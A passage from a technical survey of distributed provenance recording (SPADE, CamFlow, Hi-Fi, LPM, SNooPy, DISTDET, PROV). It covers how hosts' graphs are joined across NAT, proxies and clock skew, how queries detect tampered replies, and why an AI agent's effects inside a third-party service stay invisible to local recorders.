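Irshad and colleagues conclude that TRACE provided enough evidence to detect over 80% of the stages across all engagements, but their counts add up to 88 of 114, or 77%. They may have excluded eight of the missed stages, which would give 83%. Three of those eight came after the attackers killed SPADE, one belonged to a failed attack, and the red team blamed a configuration error for the other four.

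Only one team took part in the fifth engagement, and the low figure for that engagement in the last column depends on the team's analysis as well as the recording. The data contained evidence for the other ten stages, but the team did not find it.

These percentages are weak evidence of how well a recorder joins hosts' graphs. Nearly every stage is an event on one machine, so a recorder could get a perfect score without ever matching two artifacts. In most of the attacks, the other end of the connection belonged to the attackers, who ran no recorder, so there was no second graph to join.

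A few attacks moved between compromised machines, but for two of them, both in the fourth engagement, the data lacked the connection between the machines. In one, the attackers logged in to a machine with stolen credentials and used it to reach a second one. Irshad and colleagues still found all four stages on the first machine, because the stages did not include the connection. In the other, the attackers logged in from a machine they had already compromised.

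In a better case from the fifth engagement, the attackers again came from another compromised machine and went on to a further host. TRACE's data contained evidence of all four stages, including the incoming and outgoing connections as one machine recorded them. Irshad and colleagues don't report whether anyone matched those records to records on the other machines.

Even after `netio` was introduced, the connection that began the attack was missing in at least seven of twelve attacks in the third and fourth engagements. Joining graphs requires a kernel module that reports both endpoints, but these tests give no reason to think that such a module is sufficient. Irshad and colleagues did not measure the most useful number, which would be the share of connections between two recorded hosts for which both hosts produced the same artifact.

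### Identifiers from packets, and identifiers inside them

Three other Linux recorders link hosts by packet identifiers rather than by the time a connection began. CamFlow computes the identifiers from packets. Hi-Fi and its successor, Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), have the sender put an identifier into the packet.

Pasquier and colleagues built CamFlow's packet identifiers from header fields that don't normally change in transit, such as the addresses, the ports and the TCP sequence number, so the sender and receiver can each compute the same identifier. CamFlow reads incoming packets through a Linux security hook. No such hook exists for outgoing packets, so it reads those through Netfilter, the part of the kernel that also handles firewall rules.

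A packet is a much smaller unit than a connection. If A fetched two exports from B over one connection, a single network artifact could not show which file on B went into which file on A. CamFlow's packet vertices preserve the order in which each part of the data left B and reached A. If one packet is missed, the others can still be matched, whereas SPADE has only one artifact to match for the whole connection. However, CamFlow needs a vertex for every packet. Many network cards also split large outgoing packets and merge incoming ones at points these hooks don't cover, so some vertices may have no match on the other host.

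*Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the two ends may share no information from which to compute an identifier, so the sender chooses one and sends it with the data. The identifier consists of a counter and a random number that the machine generates at each boot. Hi-Fi writes it into the IP header's options field, which ordinary hosts can ignore.

For a message from a process on A to a process on B, the procedure has four steps:

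1. A's process hands data to the kernel, and Hi-Fi logs that the process sent to a queue with the chosen identifier.
2. Hi-Fi adds the identifier to the outgoing packet.
3. B's kernel receives the packet, and Hi-Fi on B reads the identifier.
4. B's process collects the data, and Hi-Fi logs that it received from the queue with that identifier.

UDP delivers separate messages that may arrive in any order or not at all, so each message gets its own identifier. With TCP, each end keeps one identifier for the whole connection. During the opening handshake, the server's first reply comes from the socket that listens for new clients, and the kernel then creates another socket for the conversation. Hi-Fi discards the identifier from that first reply so that the client does not attribute the conversation to the listening socket.

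Hi-Fi also avoids comparing clocks. It requires only that each send be recorded before the matching receive. The existing Linux hook for receiving ran before the data arrived, which could reverse that order, so Pohly and colleagues added another hook that runs afterwards.

They tested the method with simulated malware on three virtual machines running Hi-Fi. The malware spread from the first machine to the second, then the third. In the combined logs, a process on the first machine reads the payload file and sends it under identifier 153. A process on the second machine receives data under the same identifier and writes it to `/tmp/payload`. When the malware instead downloaded its payload from a web server without Hi-Fi, the log listed the source as "unknown". The tests demonstrate the mechanism on one small network but include no count of missed or false matches. The performance tests covered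 file and process operations, so they did not measure how much the labels slow network traffic.

Anyone who controls the network between two Hi-Fi machines can remove a label or insert a false one. *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) therefore replaces the label with a digital signature. Its system, LPM, signs the unchanging fields of the IP header and the packet's payload, then writes the signature into the options field that Hi-Fi uses for its label. The receiver checks the signature against a list of trusted public keys. If the check fails, LPM drops the packet before it reaches the application, so tampering interrupts communication but does not put a false link in the record.

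Bates and colleagues also found that Hi-Fi's random identifiers were hard to interpret without addresses, so their version of the recorder logs the remote IP address and port as well. Hosts running Hi-Fi or LPM can exchange ordinary traffic with hosts that don't. But many routers and firewalls on the public internet discard packets with IP options, which mostly limits both systems to networks that one organisation controls.

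| System | Basis of the link | Depends on clocks? | If a router between the hosts translates addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE and TRACE | Start time, addresses, ports | Yes | The two artifacts differ |
| CamFlow | Header fields of each packet | No | The identifiers differ, but other evidence may match |
| Hi-Fi | Label from the sender | No | The label works if the router preserves it |
| LPM | Signature from the sender | No | The check fails and the receiver drops the packet |

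The last entry is a result of what LPM signs. Translation changes a port number or a checksum inside the signed part of the packet, and the receiver cannot distinguish that change from an attack.

### Address translation

Network address translation (NAT) lets many machines share one address. A router replaces the sender's address, and usually the port, with its own, and reverses the change for replies. Suppose such a router, with the address 10.20.9.1, stands between A and B. The two recorders now compute their artifacts from different values:

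| | Opening end | Listening end |
|---|---|---|
| A's artifact | 10.20.0.15, port 51874 | 10.20.0.40, port 8443 |
| B's artifact | 10.20.9.1, port 40112 | 10.20.0.40, port 8443 |

The artifacts are no longer equal, so the graphs are not joined, even though each recorder correctly described what its own machine observed. The same problem arises in mapping which services call which. *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025) notes that NAT obscures the host that actually runs a service.

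The router's translation log would supply the missing connection, if the router keeps one and the investigator can get it. Pasquier and colleagues suggest comparing the packets' contents, timing and approximate length instead, but don't work out a method. Comparing contents could work even for TLS traffic, because the router changes only the headers. A recorder that stores payloads, as CamFlow optionally does, would capture the same ciphertext on both hosts. Timing and length are weaker evidence on a busy server, where many exchanges look alike.

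Translation also happens inside single machines. A *container* is a group of processes that the kernel gives a private view of the system, using namespaces. That view can include a separate network address. An AI agent in a container on A might have the address 172.17.0.2, which A translates to 10.20.0.15 in outgoing traffic. B never receives the container's address, and containers on many other machines may have the same one. Namespaces can fragment the record of one activity, and they can make records of different activities ambiguous. *CLARION*, a provenance system for containers, deals with both problems.

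Besides `localEndpoints=true`, which fills in the missing local end, SPADE has two options for containers. They too depend on kernel modules that the user must choose to build:

- `namespaces=true` reports which namespaces each process belongs to.
- `networkAddressTranslation=true` reports the address and port inside the container together with those of the host.

With the last option, A's recorder has both 172.17.0.2 and 10.20.0.15, so it can connect the process in the container to the endpoint that B observed. This handles address translation that A performs, but not translation by the router at 10.20.9.1, where neither recorder runs. Both hosts also need to record their local endpoints, so turning the options on at A does not help if B's recorder still logs only the remote endpoint.

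Poeng and Schumacher (2024) propose a related approach for containers spread over several cloud providers. To detect attackers who move from one machine to another, their system uses eBPF to associate network traffic inside the container hosts' kernels. It likewise needs access to those kernels.

### Clocks that disagree

The start time is the only one of the five values in a network artifact that the two hosts measure separately. Even with perfect clocks, they would record slightly different times. A's call to `connect` begins before B has received anything, and because the kernel queues new connections, B's program may call `accept` some time after the connection is ready.

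How much this matters depends on how precisely the recorders store the time. If they store whole seconds and their measurements differ by 80 milliseconds, the two measurements fall in different seconds for about 8% of connections, and each of those connections gets two different artifacts. If they store milliseconds, almost every connection does.

The obvious remedy is to require equal addresses and ports but accept start times within a few seconds of each other. Clients seldom reuse a port for the same server that quickly, so false matches should be rare. But the hosts then no longer compute equal identifiers on their own, which was part of the appeal of network artifacts, and some program has to collect and compare their records.

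### Proxies and load balancers

NAT alters the packets of a connection, whereas a proxy ends the connection and opens another. Many *load balancers*, which distribute requests over several servers, work like proxies. If a load balancer at 10.20.0.30 is in front of B, A's graph contains a connection from A to 10.20.0.30, and B's graph contains a connection from 10.20.0.30 to B. The two connections have different ports, start times, packet IDs and sequence numbers. A label from Hi-Fi stops at the load balancer's kernel, because the load balancer sends new packets to B. If the load balancer also decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again, the ciphertext differs too.

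A and B were never the two ends of one connection, so no choice of identifier can fix this. A recorder on the load balancer can, because its graph would share one artifact with A's graph and another with B's, and the load balancer's process would join them.

The resulting path is real but far too broad, because dependence explosion is severe in a process that may handle thousands of clients. A backward search from `report.md` would reach B and every other server that had recently replied through the same load balancer. TRACE's units could narrow the search if someone instrumented the load balancer's software and each unit handled one request. Software that keeps a pool of open connections to B complicates the search further, because a single artifact on B's side then represents requests from many clients.

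## How is a distributed provenance graph searched, and can its answers be trusted?

Matching artifacts let a search trace `report.md` past the socket on A, but A does not hold B's part of the graph. With SPADE, each host keeps its own records. When a search reaches a network artifact, it queries the host at the other end, so the accuracy and completeness of the answer depend on that host's reply.

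### One search over several hosts

An *ancestor query* finds what an item came from, and a *descendant query* finds what it went on to affect. Both start at one vertex and follow edges up to a depth limit *d*. For an ancestor query from vertex *v*, let *P* be the set of *v*'s parents, meaning the vertices its edges point to. Let *G*ₚ(*v*) be the small graph of *v*, its parents and the edges between them. The answer *l*(*v*, *d*) has a recursive definition:

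*l*(*v*, 0) = *v*

*l*(*v*, *d*) = *G*ₚ(*v*) ∪ ⋃ *l*(*p*, *d* − 1), over all *p* in *P*

Suppose an investigator on A asks for the ancestors of `report.md` with *d* = 4:

1. A looks in its own records and finds one parent, process 48213. Three steps remain.
2. The parents of that process include `tickets.csv` and the network artifact for the connection to B. Two steps remain.
3. The artifact contains B's address, so A asks B for the artifact's ancestors with a depth limit of 2.
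4. B finds process 1907, then `accounts.db`, and sends this piece of graph to A.
5. A merges the two copies of the artifact and shows the investigator one connected graph.

With *d* = 3 the answer would end at process 1907, and with *d* = 2 at the connection. The limit also keeps the search from looping indefinitely. Process 48213 sent its request over the same connection that brought the reply, so in a graph without versions the connection's artifact leads back to the process.

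B may need to query another host. If a nightly job on B had filled `accounts.db` from a third company server, C, a query with *d* = 8 would reach B with six steps left and C with two. B would return C's reply to A with its own. Hosts at the same distance can search in parallel, so the waiting time depends on the longest chain of hosts, not the total number.

### Central and local storage

Alternatively, every host can upload its records to one server, which *Efficient Querying of Distributed Provenance Stores* (Gehani, Kim and Malik, 2010) describes as the usual design at the time. The server can search all the records without querying other hosts, and its copy survives if an attacker wipes the original host.

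The main drawback is the volume of data. One machine in a US military research dataset produced 3.7 GB of logs a day, and *DISTDET* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calculates that 1,000 such machines would need 351 megabits per second just for uploads. The server is also a single point of failure, and anyone who tampers with it can alter the recorded history of the whole network.

When each host stores its own provenance records, only the relevant part of the graph has to be sent over the network. In one test of SPADE, a user copied a file between two hosts, and the source host then queried the file's descendants to a depth of eight. The receiving host had recorded 128,119 vertices and sent back 327. *Tracking and Sketching Distributed Data Provenance* (Malik, Nistor and Gehani, 2010) points out that local storage also lets users keep control of their records. That is useful when the hosts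 belong to different organisations. However, a host's records can't be queried while it is switched off.

### Sketches that save needless calls

Following a trail host by host is slow because each hop adds a network delay. A search for the path from one file to another can also be wasteful, because most hosts that received data from the first file may have no connection to the second. *Sketching Distributed Data Provenance* (Malik, Gehani and colleagues, 2013) reduces both the delay and the wasted searching with *provenance sketches*, compact summaries of each host's connections that other hosts can fetch in advance.

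The sketches use Bloom filters. A Bloom filter represents a set as a row of *m* bits, all initially 0. To add an item, a program applies *k* hash functions, each of which picks a bit, and sets those bits to 1. To look up an item, it checks the same bits. If any is 0, the item is definitely absent, and if all are 1, it is probably present, though other items may have set those bits. With *n* items in the filter, the chance that an absent item appears present (a false positive) is about (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*.

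A plain Bloom filter can store a list of connections but not which of them fed into which. Malik and colleagues designed a *matrix filter* to record both. Each of the *m* bits in its main row has its own column of *m* bits. To record that connection *s* is an ancestor of connection *t*, the program sets the bits for *t* in the main row and the bits for *s* in the column under each of them. To test the pair later, it checks whether the bits for *s* are all 1 in every one of *t*'s columns.

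When a host accepts a connection, SPADE fetches the sender's filter and copies the new connection's ancestors into the receiving host's filter, so each filter covers everything upstream. In a four-host example, data from a file on host 1 has gone out over connections N1, N2 and N3, and an investigator on host 4 asks how the data reached a file there. Host 4's filter contains N2 and N3, but not N1, as ancestors of the connection that brought in the data. Host 4 can therefore skip the intermediate host that N1 led to and contact the relevant hosts in parallel.

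Malik and colleagues tested the method on half an hour of records from the speech technology project that had used SPADEv1, divided among eight computers in different places. They also tested it on an artificial chain of nine hosts. Without sketches, queries took longer as they involved more hosts, but with sketches the time stayed about constant. The sketches rarely gave false positives in 100,000 random lookups.

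Both tests had only 16 network vertices, far fewer than a busy office computer would produce. Malik and colleagues recommend values of *m* from 100 to 500 for applications that use the network heavily. Since the columns contain *m*² bits, the largest of these filters would take only about 31 kB. A false positive causes one unnecessary call. The more serious risk comes from an optional shortcut that lets hosts reuse old copies of each other's filters. An old copy may lack a recent connection, in which case the search would miss a relevant host.

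### Replies that contradict earlier replies

The discussion so far has assumed that every host answers correctly. *Applying Provenance in APT Monitoring and Analysis* (Jenkinson, Carata and colleagues, 2017) argues that a security investigator should always assume that attackers control part of the network. Attackers can bypass a recorder that runs outside the kernel, and if they take over the kernel, they can falsify what a kernel recorder reports. Hosts also lose records through overload, full disks and crashes.

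Digital signatures help only a little. If B signs its reply, no intermediate host can alter it unnoticed, but B can still sign a false reply.

Ahmad and colleagues added a check to SPADE that compares each reply with earlier ones. It relies on two properties of the records. First, every vertex's identifier is a hash of its contents, and every edge's identifier is a hash of its contents and its two endpoints. Changing a detail such as a time or a file name therefore removes one element and adds another. Second, provenance only grows, because later events don't undo earlier ones, so anything B reported on Monday should still be in its records on Wednesday.

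Suppose that on Monday B reports that process 1907 read `accounts.db`. On Tuesday someone edits B's records to replace that file with `public.csv`. When A repeats the query on Wednesday, the old file vertex and its edge are missing, and A rejects the reply. More generally, A counts four kinds of problem:

- vertices from earlier replies that are missing
- edges from earlier replies that are missing
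- edges that lack one of their endpoints
- vertices that are cut off from the rest of the reply

Any count above zero is a *discrepancy*. The check can catch an alteration even when the new query differs from earlier ones, as long as the altered part overlaps with something A has already seen. In the two-host test, the check added less than 0.4% to the query time.

An intermediate host could also resend another host's old signed reply. To prevent this, A includes a new random number in each query, and every host must sign its reply together with that number.

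The check cannot catch a lie in the first reply, because A has nothing to compare it with. It also cannot catch a host that invents extra records and repeats them consistently. A discrepancy does not prove bad intent, because a host that deletes old records to save disk space also breaks the rule that provenance only grows, and A would reject its honest reply.

If A has already seen a share *p* of the true reply and *j* elements are missing at random, the chance that A has seen none of them is roughly (1 − *p*)^*j*. This is an upper limit on the chance that the deletion goes unnoticed, since it may also leave a loose edge or vertex. When A has seen half the reply, the limit is about one in a thousand for ten missing elements, but one in two for a single element. However, an attacker would not delete at random, and one who knows what A has already asked about can restrict the changes to other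 parts of the graph.

A's cache of earlier replies is also limited. When it is full, A discards the entire oldest reply, because removing single vertices would leave gaps that look like discrepancies. In an experiment with seven cached replies, the number of undetected changes grew with each reply discarded, and with an empty cache the check detected no changes.

Bloom filters can reduce the storage. Hosts can periodically send each other filters of the identifiers in their graphs, and A can test whether an element it remembers is still present. A false positive in this test hides a deletion. With 100 bits per element and nine hash functions, the formula above gives a false positive rate below one in a billion. Merging ten such filters into one saves space but raises the rate to about 1%, because the same number of bits represents ten times as many elements.

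### Commitments made when the data is sent

A could detect some first-time lies if B had committed to a version of events before anyone asked. *Secure Network Provenance* (Zhou, Fei and colleagues, 2011) and its prototype, SNooPy, are based on this idea. The design assumes that an attacker may fully control any number of hosts, including their recorders.

Each host keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives, the acknowledgments it gets, and changes to its local inputs. The log is a *hash chain*. If entry *k* has time *t*ₖ, type *y*ₖ and content *c*ₖ, its hash is

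*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ *y*ₖ ‖ *c*ₖ)

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins the values together. Every hash depends on all earlier entries, so nobody can change an old entry without changing the latest hash. If B sent its export to A under SNooPy, the exchange would go as follows:

1. B logs the message and computes the new hash.
2. B sends the message with the previous hash, the time, and a signature on the time and the new hash.
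3. A recomputes the hash, checks the signature and time, and keeps the signed hash as evidence. It then logs the message.
4. A returns an acknowledgment with a signed hash of its own log, and B checks and stores that.

If no valid acknowledgment arrives in time, B alerts the system's operator.

An investigator who later doubts the export asks B for its log. If the log does not match the signed hash that A holds, B has tampered with it. If it matches, the investigator replays it by running B's software again on the logged inputs and checking whether it produces the same messages. SNooPy colours a vertex black if the replay confirms it, red if the replay proves misbehaviour, and yellow while the host has not answered. The investigator also collects the hashes that B signed for other hosts, in case B kept two versions of its log.

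Zhou and colleagues proved that a host that follows the rules never gets a red vertex, so an attacker cannot frame it. They also proved that if a fault affects at least one such host, directly or through a chain of messages, the search will lead to a red or yellow vertex on a faulty host.

Zhou and colleagues tested SNooPy on a program that counted words in a large text, after injecting 9,991 false occurrences of "squirrel" into one machine's count. The program reported 10,000 occurrences. SNooPy traced 9,993 of them to that machine, and three and four to the two other machines that contributed. Replaying the first machine's work confirmed two of its occurrences and marked the 9,991 injected ones in red.

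The guarantees still leave some lies undetected. B can log a false local input, for example by claiming that `accounts.db` contained different data, and the replay will reproduce the consequences. Two compromised hosts can exchange messages in secret. An attacker can also destroy a host's log. The missing part will show up as yellow, but the investigator may be unable to search beyond it.

SNooPy also needs a certificate for every host, roughly synchronised clocks, and permission for investigators to see the whole graph. The replay works only if the software always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Where it doesn't, someone can write a looser rule for which inputs an output may have come from. An AI agent's process might be easier to replay than expected, since the model's answers reach it as messages and would be in the log. But the log would not show whether the provider's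 model produced them.

Zhou and colleagues measured the overhead on three systems: Quagga, which exchanges internet routes; Chord, which spreads a lookup table over many machines; and Hadoop, which processes large files in parallel.

| | Quagga | Chord | Hadoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average message | 68 bytes | 145 bytes | 1.08 MB |
| Traffic overhead | factor of 16.1 | between the other two | 0.2% |
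| Log growth per host | 0.74 MB a minute | 0.066 MB a minute with 50 hosts | under 0.1 MB a minute |
| Query time | under 5 s and 19 s | under 5 s | 68 s |

SNooPy adds about 365 bytes to each message, including its acknowledgment, so the relative overhead is greater for smaller messages. It would be roughly a third for a 1 kB web request. Sending Quagga's messages in batches every 100 milliseconds reduced the overhead factor from 16.1 to 4.8. Zhou and colleagues estimate that signing, checking signatures and hashing took less than 4% of one core in all three systems. They also measured Quagga's total processor use, which rose from 0.9% to 5.4% of one core. These tests used 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are too short by current standards, so the signature overhead would be different in a new implementation.

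### How widely are such systems deployed?

DISTDET has the largest reported deployment of the systems discussed here, with more than 22,000 hosts at over 50 companies. Dong and colleagues report that this beta deployment had run for more than six months and found over 900 real attacks. It shows that companies will accept provenance recording on ordinary machines, but not that they routinely join the graphs.

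In DISTDET, each host builds a model of normal activity, flags events that don't fit, and sends a central server a small graph of each alarm and the processes around it. The full records stay on the host. In a two-week trial with 1,130 hosts, this reduced upload traffic from 11.28 megabits per second to 17.08 kilobits per second.

The server's alarm graphs may not connect across hosts. In a case study by Dong and colleagues, attackers in a two-machine test used Windows remote desktop to move from one machine to the other, and the alarms formed two separate groups. The investigators requested more records from both machines, found the remote desktop program on one and the matching login activity on the other, and used the network events to connect the groups. Dong and colleagues do not report how often customers connect groups this way.

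DISTDET also assumes that attackers cannot alter or delete the logs, so it lacks SNooPy's protection against a compromised host. ExecWeave and Agent-Warden, two 2026 recorders made for AI agents, each cover a single machine.

Every method in this section requires the remote machine to take part, and the ticket service T does not. B has to answer more than once before A can notice a change, and SNooPy needs B's signature when the data is sent. A descendant query from `tickets.csv` will find the AI agent's process, `report.md` and the artifact for the connection to T, but A has no host to send the rest of the query to.

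## Why do effects inside a third-party service stay invisible?

No recorder on host A, however thorough, can follow the AI agent's requests into the ticket service T. The argument has three steps:

1. A process on A cannot open a file, start another process or use a socket without asking A's kernel. A recorder inside that kernel can therefore catch every such operation, at least in principle. Pasquier and colleagues define CamFlow's coverage in this way, as all interactions between processes and kernel objects.
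2. T's ticket is not an object of A's kernel. It is a row in a database on T's machines, and the processes that change it make their requests to T's kernels.
3. A complete record of A therefore implies nothing about what happened to the ticket.

The ProvMark tests showed that real recorders miss some operations even on a single machine. Fixing those gaps would strengthen the first step but would not change the third.

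When a process deletes `report.md`, A's kernel removes the file itself, so the recorder can determine from the kernel's result whether the deletion worked. A's kernel only passes on bytes when the process asks the service to delete the ticket, so the result doesn't show whether the ticket was deleted.

A file on a network drive is an intermediate case. A's kernel handles the request to delete the file and receives the file server's answer, so the graph can include both the file and the outcome. The graph will still lack anything other machines do to the file and any copy the server keeps. Gehani and Tariq mention PA-NFS, an extension of the network file system NFS that records provenance across a local network, but it too needs a cooperating server.

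Readers can easily mistake the missing part of the graph for evidence that nothing happened. Wong and Chen made it a design rule that ExecWeave shows remote execution as a limit of the record and never as negative evidence.

### Two worlds with the same graph

Suppose the AI agent sends its request to delete the ticket. T might hide the ticket by setting a flag on its row, and its staff could restore it at any time. Or T might erase the row and email the customer that the complaint is closed. In both cases T returns the same reply, status code 204, which means the request succeeded and there is nothing further to send.

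Call the two worlds *w*₁ and *w*₂. Let *O*(*w*) be everything that A's kernel handles in world *w*, including the bytes it receives and the times they arrive. The recorder builds its graph *G* from *O*(*w*) alone, so

if *O*(*w*₁) = *O*(*w*₂), then *G*(*w*₁) = *G*(*w*₂), and *f*(*G*(*w*₁)) = *f*(*G*(*w*₂)) for every analysis *f*.

An analysis that gives the answer "the ticket still exists" in the first world must give the same answer in the second, where that answer is false. More computing power or a better algorithm would not help. Neither would decrypting the traffic, because the decrypted replies are also identical.

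Real cases may not quite meet this strict condition. T might take a few milliseconds longer to erase a row and send an email than to set a flag, and A's recorder stores the time of the reply. Someone who had measured both operations many times might guess from the delay which one T performed, but they would be using knowledge of T that A's graph does not contain.

Outside knowledge is also what weakens the conclusion in practice. Suppose T's documentation promises that a successful DELETE request erases the ticket and emails the customer before T replies. An investigator who trusts this promise can rule out the first world. The inference depends on three further facts:

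- The agent did send a DELETE request for this ticket and receive a success code. TLS keeps both out of A's graph, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the application's log.
- The documentation describes the version of T that was running that day, with the settings that the employee's company had chosen. An administrator may have switched the emails off.
- T's software does what its documentation promises.

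The general rules of HTTP cannot replace such a promise, because they define DELETE as a request to remove the link between an address and a record, and the server may keep the record itself. Requesting the ticket from T again may not help, since many services return "not found" for both hidden and erased records.

### What joining A's graph to T's would need

The search could continue into T if T, like server B, recorded its own activity, produced identifiers that match A's and accepted A's queries. Unlike B, T would also have to keep other customers' data out of its answers. Nobody seems to have measured how often services fail each of these conditions, but there are good reasons to expect most to fail all four.

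Whole-system recording is uncommon. Pasquier and colleagues wrote in 2017 that none of the earlier recorders had been widely adopted. The second version of one of these, PASS, took more than two years and several dozen person-months, about a third of which went into moving to a newer Linux kernel. CamFlow is much easier to maintain, but in one test it reduced the number of requests an Apache web server could handle by 12%. A third-party service that ran such a recorder would be accepting the slowdown mainly for the benefit of other companies' investigators.

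T may not be able to record everything, even if its owner wants it to. *Transparent Web Service Auditing via Network Provenance Functions* (Bates, Hassan and colleagues, 2017) points out that cloud services combine components from many developers, and that other companies run some of them. The service's owner often cannot modify these components.

The same structure makes identifiers hard to match. Every machine between A and T's database, including any in a delivery network, would need a recorder, as with the load balancer in front of B. T's load balancer and a shared pool of database connections determine which processes handle each request.

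T also has little reason to let customers query the result. Its graph would reveal file names, internal addresses, program versions and command lines, all useful to an attacker. Tan, Groth and colleagues observe in *Security Issues in a SOA-Based Provenance System* that provenance has its own security requirements, beyond those of the system it describes. SPADE's early users in the speech technology project also came from different organisations, but they were building one product together.

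Separating the customers' provenance may be the hardest part. CamFlow was designed for cloud providers to run, so that they could send each tenant the provenance of that tenant's applications. This can work when tenants run their own processes in their own containers, but T's customers all share the processes that T runs.

### If T ran SPADE and shared everything

Even if T met every condition, running SPADE on each machine and answering any query from A, the investigator would not learn what happened to the ticket. A descendant query from A's network artifact would return a correct path through T's load balancer, a web server, an application process and a database process, but the path would end at a database file.

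| What T's software does | What T's operating system graph contains |
|---|---|
| Sets a "hidden" flag on the ticket | A database process writes to a file |
| Erases the ticket | A database process writes to a file |
| Changes another customer's ticket | A database process writes to a file |
| Emails the customer | A process sends data to a mail server |

The *semantic gap* is the difference between what the operating system handles (bytes, files and sockets) and what they represent in the application. Bates and colleagues give the example of someone who reads sensitive records without permission. The operating system records a file access that looks the same as a legitimate one, with no tables, rows or columns.

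In the two-worlds test, T's full graph would show the email, because only the second world has a new message to a mail server. The graph might not show whether T hid the ticket or erased it.

The table slightly overstates what a host graph would record. Databases such as PostgreSQL first add each change to a log file, and a separate background process may update the file that stores the data minutes later. The process that handled the deletion may never write to that file. The 2012 version of SPADE would have recorded even less. On Linux, Gehani and Tariq left out individual reads and writes because recording them would have slowed the machine noticeably. SPADE instead inferred them from how a process had opened each file. A database process that opened its files at 8:00 would therefore add nothing to the graph when it deleted a ticket at 10:42.

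Dependence explosion is a separate problem. After an application process handles A's request, every later reply from that process appears to depend on the request, whichever customer receives the reply. The database connects all the application processes, so these false dependences soon reach every customer. T could not give A only the part of the graph about A's company, because the graph at this level does not separate one customer's activity from another's.

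T could reduce both problems by changing its own software. To separate requests, Bates and colleagues inserted two function calls into the Apache web server, one before it handles a request and one after. The first call sends the recorder a new identifier, the client's address and the process number. In a test with an online shop, these messages took 0.14 and 0.17 milliseconds on average.

They demonstrated the benefit with an attack in which a malicious image file opened a remote shell on the server. The operating system recorded the shell and the commands run in it, but without the boundaries between requests, it would have been hard to tell which client had sent the image.

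T could use application logs to address the semantic gap. CamFlow provides a special file to which a web server or database can write its usual log. It turns each line into a vertex and attaches that vertex to the version of the process that wrote the line, so "deleted ticket 4711" could appear beside the matching file write. Bates and colleagues instead put proxies between the service's components to interpret their messages. Some databases track provenance themselves, using methods that had been known for more than a decade by 2017, but Bates and colleagues found that year that few if any mainstream products had adopted them.

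Each of these remedies requires a change inside T, so none is available to T's customers.

### Effects that continue after the reply

Much of what a request causes may happen after the client has its answer. One of Bates and colleagues' examples is Parse, a backend service that supported more than 180,000 mobile apps. A request to Parse went through a load balancer and a web server to an application server. The application server queried several databases and might also send messages to separate push servers, which notified users' phones.

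The deletion in the ticket example might continue like this (the times are invented):

| Time | Effect | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42:12 | T replies that the deletion succeeded | A and T |
| 10:42:13 | T notifies the billing system | T and the billing company |
| 10:42:40 | A queued job emails the customer | T and the mail providers |
| 10:47 | T removes the ticket from its search index | T |
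| 02:00 | A nightly backup copies the database without the ticket | T and perhaps a storage company |
| Next morning | The customer reads the email and cancels a contract | The customer, or whoever takes the call |

Nothing T does after 10:42:12 can change a reply that A already has, so A's evidence up to that moment is the same whether or not the later effects occur. Only a further message to A could show whether they did. The reply can include T's plan to send an email, but not confirmation that the customer received it. Some services signal this delay with status code 202, which means the server has accepted a request but may not have acted on it yet.

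T's own graph could not cover all of this either. The billing system is a third-party service to T, so T's record of the notification ends at a socket, just as A's record of the deletion does. Inside T, a queued job usually runs in a different process from the one that received the request. The graph would connect the two processes through the queue, but it would also connect them to every other job the queue had handled.

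Copies of the ticket spread in the same way. A search index, a cache and a backup may each keep a different version for a different length of time.

Human reactions leave no trace in any kernel, although PROV can represent them. *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015) stresses that people can perform its activities as readily as software can. But someone has to write those reactions down, and a customer who cancels a contract has no reason to enter an explanation in A's recorder.

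### Could services document their own work?

T's programmers know what a ticket is and which part of their code sends the email. If T described its actions in those terms, the description could avoid the semantic gap and the confusion between customers, and A would not need access to T's kernels. This is the best answer to the argument so far. Researchers had built working versions by 2005.

PASOA (Provenance Aware Service Oriented Architecture) was a research project on scientific computing with services from many providers. Its goal was to let scientists find out how a result came about and when it was no longer valid. In its design, each client and service sends *p-assertions*, which are statements about its own actions, to a separate service called a *provenance store*, which keeps them and answers queries. A p-assertion can report a message's content, a service's internal state, or which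 incoming messages led to an outgoing one.

A related European project developed the architecture further. According to the PROVENANCE consortium (2006), participants can send their statements late and in any order, so a service can keep working without waiting for the store.

Miles (2005) describes a small demonstration with a web service for a baker, one for each of four cooks, and a client that acted as the customer. An add-on to the software that handled the services' messages automatically recorded every exchange, so the programmers did not have to change the services' main code. The customer could later query these records to check whether the cooks had used the right proportions for the size of the cake.

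In the ticket example, A's application would record that it sent a request to delete ticket 4711. T would record that it received the request and, as a result, erased the row and sent an email. Both records would refer to the same message, so nobody would need to compare clocks, ports or packets. An investigator could then tell the two worlds apart, provided that T's record was true. T's programmers would have to add the statement about the row themselves, because the reply is the same in both worlds and an add-on that records only messages would miss the difference.

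Researchers applied the approach to bioinformatics, aerospace engineering and organ transplant management. In one bioinformatics case, recording increased the running time by 13%. There is no sign that commercial web services adopted it.

The idea had more influence on standards. Moreau and colleagues explain that scientific workflows often call remote services, so local logs are inadequate and the services need to keep compatible records. A series of "provenance challenges" tested whether this was possible. In the second, which began in 2006, 14 teams treated the steps of one workflow as if different systems had run them, shared their records and tried to answer questions across the combined set. The results led to OPM and then to PROV. The teams could therefore combine their records, but all of them had volunteered.

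### Provenance links and pingbacks

PROV defines how to describe provenance, and *PROV-AQ* (Moreau, Hartig and colleagues, 2013) explains how to find it on the web. When a client fetches a resource, the server's reply can include a `has_provenance` link to a provenance record. Another link can point to a query service, which may let the client choose how many steps back the answer goes, much like the depth limit in SPADE.

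If T supported this, the AI agent's application could fetch the ticket, follow the link and read what T had done with the ticket. Deletion makes this harder. PROV-AQ describes these links only for requests that read a resource, not for others such as DELETE. It also doesn't define what a link means when the reply is an error, and a request for a deleted ticket usually returns "not found". The application would therefore need to have saved the provenance record's address before the deletion.

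PROV-AQ also includes *pingback*, which lets the publisher of a resource learn about later uses. The publisher's reply includes an address where anyone who uses the resource can send a list of provenance records. If the employee's company published `tickets.csv` with a pingback address, T could report what it had made from the data. A descendant query from A cannot reach this information.

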